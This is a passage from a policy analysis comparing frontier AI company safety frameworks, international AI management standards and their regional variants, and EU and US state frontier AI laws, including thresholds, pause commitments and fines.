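An output floor would be even harder to copy, because it limits how far a bank's own model can go below the result of a standard method. AI companies could use a shared test of dangerous capabilities as the standard method, but they would first have to agree on one. Small differences in measurement also matter more for AI, because a company whose result falls just below a capability threshold may not add the stronger safeguards at all, while a bank whose estimate is slightly low is only slightly short of capital.

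Peer review also requires a standard that those under review have agreed to. Basel reviewers could call an EU rule a deviation because the EU's own supervisors had helped write the Basel text. Stelling and colleagues, however, graded AI companies' safety frameworks against criteria the companies had never agreed to meet. The Seoul commitments contain no common threshold, so a reviewer could check whether a company has set one but not whether that threshold is too lenient.

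## The safety frameworks of AI companies

The Seoul commitments for AI companies, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, leave each company to decide what level of risk is too high. Bank supervisors, by contrast, agreed on a common minimum before their national rules diverged.

### What the companies agreed to in Seoul

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, summarizes the commitments as three outcomes for companies to achieve: managing the risks of their models, being accountable for doing so, and being open about their methods. To manage risk, each company promised to set its own thresholds, but nobody defined words like "severe" and "intolerable" for all companies. A company can therefore keep its promise while choosing which risks to cover, which safeguards are enough and where the limit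 lies.

The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and can raise them.

The loose wording probably made agreement possible. Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies with different thresholds, so common thresholds would have forced at least one of them to rewrite its policy before signing. The loose wording also made joining easy. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

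At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, including the point at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were still calling for common thresholds.

The AI companies' safety frameworks differed from the start, unlike the F-111 and NH90 programmes, whose partners planned a common design and then changed it. The Seoul text never required the companies to make their frameworks more alike. Because there is no shared threshold, outsiders can observe drift only by comparing a company's newest policy with its older ones.

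### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic revised its policy five times in the first seven months of 2026, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's main framework dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in August 2026. Anterola and colleagues used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
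|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Trigger | What a model can do and, for sabotage, how much people rely on it | What a model can do, at a High or Critical level | For cyberattacks, the extra harm to expect from the model's help |
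| Test | Not fixed in advance | Automated tests, followed by closer study by experts | Regular tests meant to give early warning |
| Safeguards | The company's own plans, plus stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Security and deployment measures for the level reached |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
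| Publication | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some parts removed | Results with major model releases | Results with major model releases |

The frameworks differ most in method over whether they rely on fixed thresholds or on arguments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that a developer should instead make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. When Anthropic first gave up fixed tests in 2024, it said that they might miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These are good reasons, and the 13 months it took to write the printer profile under Common Criteria support them. But an outsider can't repeat an argument the way a laboratory can repeat a test. Anthropic concedes that developers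 may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge all the assessments.

All three companies make the final decision themselves. At Anthropic, if leaders justify going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is an outside body with a say in who sits on the board.

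OpenAI now has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to OpenAI (2026), it explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These categories differ from the three in the older framework. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate documents. An outsider comparing two companies may therefore first have to work out which of each company's documents to use.

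### One cyber result, several different duties

OpenAI's High level covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its next level, Critical, covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Google DeepMind has a single level, for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

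Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't commit the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a particular level of cyber skill. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic named destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold and safeguards weren't yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0 without settling the question, and version 3.4 doesn't restore it. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber skills, and it says documents such as its usage policy deal with other risks.

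The table applies these rules to three invented test results.

| What the test shows | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can attack a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish | High, so safeguards before release | Depends on the extra harm | No threshold |
| It can also break into many hardened critical systems through unknown flaws | Critical, so safeguards during development too | Probably crosses its only level | No threshold |
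| It can only help criminals write more convincing emails for stealing passwords | Probably below High | Could cross if the extra harm is severe | No threshold |

The last row shows that OpenAI's rule isn't always the stricter one. A modest skill can cause great damage if enough criminals use it, and a harm-based threshold can cover that case.

To apply a harm-based threshold, a company has to estimate things that no test of the model measures. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attacks a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly damage is $200 million. If a new model is sold to the public, they might make 15,000 attacks, of which 3% succeed, raising the damage by $250 million to $450 million. If only vetted security firms can use the model, the extra damage might be $25 million. The model has the same skills in both cases. Whether it crosses the threshold depends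 on who the company assumes will have access and whether $250 million counts as "severe", a term the threshold doesn't define with a figure.

Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold close enough to align, because both describe roughly the same harm. They see no prospect of aligning OpenAI's Critical level, since neither of the other companies has an equivalent. This gap soon mattered in practice, when OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber skills in Astra, a model it was about to release. If Anthropic had built the same model, its policy would have given it no cyber level to report.

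### Counting what the policies share

METR reviewed 12 company policies and found accountability mechanisms in all of them. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and rules on how often to run tests each appeared in nine policies, and conditions for halting development appeared in eight.

These counts show only whether a policy covers a subject, so the omissions may be more informative. Four of the 12 policies set no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul signatories promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The three policies without capability thresholds could still define intolerable risk another way. METR made its count in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its rules on pausing.

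The frameworks look much weaker when each commitment is scored for strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

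Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, because most used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Someone who read only the framework couldn't predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had broken its commitments.

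In this version of the study, the companies' combined best practices would score 54%, slightly more than the 51% mentioned earlier. The gap between best practice and the median company is widest for governance, where best practice scores 75% and the median company 20%. Governance practices should also be the easiest to copy, since appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't depend on unsolved science. Yet only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

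The 54% could support an argument for variants, since different companies came up with different good ideas and a single text written in 2023 might have had fewer of them. But that benefit depends on companies copying each other's ideas, and the low median suggests they mostly hadn't.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cover what companies wrote rather than what they did, and that some of the scoring is subjective. They also scored companies against an ideal taken from an earlier proposal led by one of them, Siméon Campos, so a company with a different but sensible approach could lose marks. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its score of 34% doesn't apply to the current version.

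### When Anthropic would still pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the company's commitment to pause conditional. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the second list. It argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet,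 but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. The rules apply to models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
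- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily wait.

None of these covers the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and one is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, but doesn't promise one.

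The second rule is also hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are five, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each. It would then have evidence about all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

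In principle, conditional promises are a reasonable answer to the many-player prisoner's dilemma in the simple model of tailoring. Each company cooperates as long as the others do, so none has to sacrifice alone. But companies must be able to see whether the others are cooperating, and their incompatible thresholds and tests make that difficult. The variants therefore weaken the promises meant to keep companies from undercutting each other.

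### The problem with comparing oneself to rivals

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

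By giving public notice, a company would at least declare that such an adjustment was a deviation, but the check on overall risk is less reassuring. If five companies each offer a model that could help someone build a weapon, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would hardly reduce the danger, because a criminal could use one of the other four. The danger therefore remains. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together in this way.

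Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. If the company relies on such a comparison when industry-wide risk is high, it must say so in its Risk Report, explain how its models compare with competitors', and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures let others criticize the company's reasoning, but they don't reduce the risk.

### Smaller changes, in both directions

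Companies have also changed many less prominent rules. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum time between full assessments of a model from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had left too little time for thorough tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. Two months later, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard had to stop. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from many users getting around the safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model.

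Other changes made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes goals for improving its safeguards, and it describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of these goals almost three months early, in October 2026, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic itself judged the result by comparing the system with the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses.

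OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 on the grounds that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed out that OpenAI's earlier Critical level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which seems to be a severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same period, considered the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

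A running list of changes to a safety policy helps outsiders tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them. Anthropic includes one in its policy and gives reasons for most entries. Stelling and colleagues found cases where companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Even a good list is limited, because it compares a policy only with the same company's previous version.

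### A threshold that Anthropic revised shortly before reaching it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows what can happen when a company writes, interprets and revises its own rule. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. AI progress at twice the normal rate, whether observed or only expected, also meets it if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

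Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a year of better algorithms and more computing power normally has the same effect as multiplying the training effort by 9. At double the rate, the multiple would be 9 × 9, or 81.

On 8 July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition to exclude cases in which AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed steady or slowed for other reasons. The company said it wanted to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that the threshold had been difficult to define.

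Its next Risk Report covered the models it had one week later, on 15 July, and put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the example above, that would multiply the training effort by about 76 instead of 81, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

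On 9 November Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day it announced in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, but outsiders haven't seen enough of the forecasts to check the claim in the filing.

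The two statements also leave some of Anthropic's duties unclear. Its policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and its promises to delay also apply to such models. If Anthropic has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, it could argue that neither duty applies yet.

Four months after changing the threshold's definition in July, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, when it could have waited for firmer evidence, and it gave METR access to confidential data. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the company changed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold. But unlike a bank near its capital minimum, which can't rewrite the definition of capital, Anthropic's leaders and board could change their definition without outside approval, and they only had to consult the company's own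 trust. They may soon do so again, since in November the company was considering another revision to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### Can competition make the frameworks stricter?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also push companies towards better safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and others copy it to attract staff, customers and good publicity. When recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always then become much more interested in the practice.

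The spread of the frameworks is some evidence for this. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and two years later 12 companies had one. GovAI adds that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on such frameworks. But a framework is easy to copy, and it was mainly the format that spread. The median score of 18% suggests that the demanding parts spread much less. Amodei's account of recruitment is also an anecdote from someone with an interest in it, and he doesn't deny that commercial competition can lower standards.

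In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic takes part in two races at once. It pushes others to build ever more capable models by doing so itself, and it invites them to match a safety standard he calls "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company doesn't have to be in the lead to set a good example.

Anthropic has gone further than its written policy clearly requires. It postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trying out a rule that new frontier models may not help make their successors more capable for the first 14 days after training. So the company still slows down sometimes, even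 though it has weakened its promise to pause. But rivals can't rely on a delay that Anthropic may end when it likes. The 14-day wait is a large enough sacrifice to be a better test of the Race to the Top than another published framework. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt it voluntarily, Amodei will have a much stronger case.

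## International AI standards and their regional versions

A formal international standard takes longer to change than a company's safety framework because experts from many countries have to agree on the text, but lawmakers can refer to it instead of writing the technical details themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. India and Australia adopted it unchanged. The EU wrote a different standard for its AI Act, and China and the United States have their own texts. Most of these texts deal more with everyday uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, than with frontier AI.

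### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards that national bodies help to write. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC do similar work for the standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Britain and Türkiye.

A national body can adopt an international standard unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) published ISO/IEC 42001 as an Indian Standard "without deviations", and Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is also identical. A national body can also change the text, but ISO and IEC then expect it to label its version as modified and explain each technical change.

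Members of CEN and CENELEC have less freedom because they must give every European standard the status of a national standard without altering it, according to the cover page of a draft published by the Slovenian body SIST (2026). For example, Estonia's standards body, EVS, publishes the European AI standard as EVS-EN 18286. This rule prevents 34 national variants, but Europe as a whole can still have its own. When the European Commission requests a standard, the European bodies can adopt an international text, adapt one or write a new one.

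### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. According to ISO's *Information technology* (2023), it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. An organisation must set an AI policy, assess risks, train its staff, audit itself and correct problems. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. The standard lists controls, and an organisation can leave some out if it justifies the omission.

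An outside auditor can then certify that the management system meets the standard, but this doesn't certify that any particular product is safe. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, the auditor would check whether the company assesses the software's risks and has someone responsible for them, but wouldn't decide how often the software may wrongly reject a qualified applicant. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both earn the certificate while using different thresholds for when a model's cyberattack skills count as dangerous.

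### Why Europe wrote its own text

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border management. Article 17 requires these companies to have a quality management system, and Articles 9 to 15 set requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, so the Commission would have lowered the legal duty in practice if it had cited an international standard that demands less than Article 17.

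The public draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), gives a good idea of why its drafters didn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | European draft, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Purpose | Responsible AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights |
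| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | The probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment |
| Goals | Objectives that fit the organisation's AI policy | Measurable goals for meeting legal requirements throughout a system's life |

The definition of risk makes the most practical difference. If the hiring software rejects qualified applicants who never find out why, they won't complain or sue, so the company may see little risk to its own objectives. Under the European definition, the risk depends on how likely the applicants are to be harmed and how seriously, whatever the effect on the company. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on individuals, but it leaves the organisation more freedom to decide what to do about them.

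The draft also changes what "quality" means. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations, while in the European draft it means meeting legal requirements. An employer might be very happy with software that quickly rejects older job applicants, even though it could violate the applicants' rights.

The draft's testing rules are another example. They require a company to write test plans that state in advance which results are acceptable, using numerical limits or other verifiable measures. Others must be able to reproduce the tests. But the company chooses the limits, so two makers of hiring software could follow the draft and accept different error rates, much as the Seoul signatories have different thresholds. The final standard may differ in detail.

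The European draft adapts parts of existing ISO texts. Its notes mark one clause as identical to ISO/IEC 42001 and several as modified, including those on top management's duties and on objectives. The draft also takes many definitions from a common text that ISO uses for all its management standards, and states what it has changed. For example, it defines a requirement as something "stated and obligatory" and notes that it has removed the words "generally implied" from ISO's version. Readers can therefore see many of the deviations without comparing the texts line by line.

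### One finished standard and many late ones

In May 2023, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. In October 2025, they adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, including letting drafts go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public comment stage, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

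The quality management standard was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from 2 December. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. In late October, the European Parliament's research service reported that the other standards were all still in development.

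This first standard, EN 18286, covers only part of what a high-risk system needs. It gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, but the hiring-software company must show separately that its product is accurate enough and that people can oversee it. Until the remaining standards are ready, the company must use other standards or its own technical solutions, and the October 2025 draft requires it to justify these with evidence.

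The risk management standard is further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for public comment only in May 2026. EN 18286 took 12 months to go from public comment to citation in the Official Journal. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission could cite it in May 2027.

Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 about two months after its publication, and India took about seven. Europe needed 41 months from the Commission's request to the first citation, partly because it was writing a new text. The Australian and Indian figures leave out the years ISO and IEC had already spent drafting the standard, but the comparison still shows how much time a country can save by adopting an existing one.

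### How the delay postponed legal duties

In July 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI. The start date for uses such as hiring and border management moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI used as a safety component in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the postponement is meant to allow time for the standards and other support measures. If the risk management standard arrives in May 2027, companies will have about seven months to apply it before the first requirements take effect.

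The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also cites delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance as a reason. It states that these delays, together with the missing standards, had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The standards are voluntary, so the duties could have applied without the standards, but each company would then have had to work out how to comply and persuade the authorities that its solution was good enough.

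Postponing duties because standards are late gives companies that don't want those duties a reason to slow the drafting, and companies can send experts to the drafting committees. This doesn't mean anyone has deliberately delayed the AI standards. Disagreement over a difficult subject could explain the missed deadlines just as well, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which was the cause. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how open and inclusive the drafting was. On 27 November 2026 she called for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

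### China's numerical pass marks

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, which became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but it still matters in practice because companies use the requirements for the safety assessment they submit to regulators before offering a service to the public.

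Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft, the Chinese text sets pass marks. In the 2024 version, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must use at least 1,000 of them in each test. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

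These numbers make the duty clearer, but they don't make Chinese results comparable with those from elsewhere. Each company builds its own question bank, so a company with easier questions can pass more easily. The text also lists 31 risks, the first group of which covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Both the Chinese list and the AI Act address discrimination, but a combined pass rate for all 31 risks is weak evidence of how a model would do on discrimination alone. A European regulator could learn more from the individual questions and answers than from the overall score.

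### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The United States relies more on voluntary guidance. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations can use as much of the framework as they like, and NIST doesn't certify that they follow it.

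Faveri and colleagues describe how an executive order from President Biden gave NIST a larger role, including writing guidelines to encourage standardisation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The NIST framework remained in place because it predates the order, but the change shows how quickly a president can alter the policy behind American AI guidance.

NIST also publishes tables, called crosswalks, that match parts of its framework to parts of other texts. One covers ISO/IEC 42001 and another covers AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore. A company that already follows NIST's framework can use a crosswalk to find related clauses in the other text and see which subjects it hasn't dealt with yet. Publishing crosswalks takes little effort and helps companies work with several texts without any country having to change its own.

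### What a mapping can't show

The European draft contains a similar table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and it shows that such mappings can mislead. The table gives clause 4.2 the same title in both texts, "Understanding the needs and expectations of interested parties". But in the body of the European draft, clause 4.2 is titled "Identifying regulatory requirements" and tells companies to work out which laws apply to their systems; a company may understand what its customers expect without knowing this.

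The draft has a second table for ISO 9001, which is almost the same as the first. Judging by the tables alone, the European text has about as much in common with a general quality standard as with the international standard for AI. That is because ISO's management standards all have a similar structure, with chapters on leadership, planning, support and so on. The first table even gives a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 the title it has in ISO 9001. (These may be slips that the drafters corrected in the final version.)

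A better table would compare what each clause requires and what evidence would satisfy it. Even that table wouldn't show whether a company had done the work properly. Unlike Common Criteria, a mapping between two AI texts comes with no shared test methods and no checks on certifiers, so it can help a company prepare for a second audit but can't replace that audit.

### Duplication and the level of protection

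Companies complain about too many overlapping rules and standards. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) argues in *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025) that differing rules raise compliance costs, limit where companies can sell and hurt small companies most. It wants governments to prefer global, industry-driven standards to national or regional ones. The ICC represents businesses, and its summary gives no figures for the extra cost, but the complaint is plausible. A small company that sells hiring software in Europe and Australia may need an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its Australian customers and still have to show that it meets the European standard.

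The EU has good reason to depart from an international standard that lacks something its law requires. ISO and IEC need agreement among countries that have no equivalent of the AI Act, so their standards are unlikely to contain all its duties. If the EU still presumed that companies following those standards complied with the Act, countries that had no part in passing it could in effect weaken it. A standard that supports the Act also has to follow the EU legislators' choice to protect fundamental rights, although the ICC objects to standards that serve a policy agenda instead of technical excellence.

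This answer justifies only the differences that protect someone. The European draft also changes "conception" to "inception" in a life-cycle definition it borrows from an international standard. That change makes nobody safer, but anyone comparing the two texts has to check whether it matters. The drafters might have done better to keep ISO/IEC 42001 as a common core and put the European duties in a supplement. But the draft's new meanings of "risk" and "quality" affect many clauses, so a supplement would have had to amend much of the core and might have been harder to follow.

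The duplication may also be smaller than the number of texts suggests. The draft doesn't require a separate management system, so a company can add the European requirements to the one it already has. The draft lists ten standards or parts of standards for the AI Act, including itself, and two of them are joint texts with ISO and IEC. One covers how AI systems keep logs, and the other covers how to evaluate systems that process language. A log of what a system did can be as useful to an investigator in Europe as to one in Australia, so there is less reason for a European variant of the logging standard.

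The EU can still avoid creating an unnecessary variant for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested a standard for these models. It pointed companies instead to a code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of compliance. If the Commission requests a standard, it could ask the drafters to start from a suitable international text, if one exists, and to name the legal duty that requires each change.

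## Frontier AI laws in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, so the European Commission points them to a code of practice. Three US states have created similar duties. California passed its law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois then copied most of its definitions. All of these regimes require each company to write its own safety framework, and none sets a maximum level of danger for a model. Companies' thresholds can therefore differ even when the laws match almost word for word.

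### The four regimes compared

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into specific steps for companies that sign it.

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold, and count any further training of the same model. Most of their duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller companies above the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about new models and report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

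| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Harm | Large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| What companies publish | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk; full documents go to the EU's AI Office | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, with risk summaries that computers can read |
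| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | Company describes its use of third parties | Same as California | Yearly independent audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
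| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

The states count harm as catastrophic only if it has certain causes. The law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits these to a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's definition sets no minimum number of deaths and includes damage to fundamental rights.

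The fines differ even more than the definitions. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover. A company that treats fines as a business expense therefore has much more reason to worry about penalties from the EU than from California.

### How far New York and Illinois copied California

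California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. When he signed SB 53 a year later, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's legislature had already passed a different law, the RAISE Act. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Fines could reach $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with language from California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

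The copying extends to the reasons for the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes California's finding that voluntary frameworks haven't produced consistent disclosure, with only a few words changed. California, New York and Illinois all require a framework to cover the same ten subjects.

New York still kept some provisions of its own. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call the 72-hour deadline a "marked departure" from California's 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can add reporting and publication requirements, so New York's rules can diverge from California's without another law.

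Illinois legislators modelled SB 315 on both laws, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois adopted New York's deadline and fines and became the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

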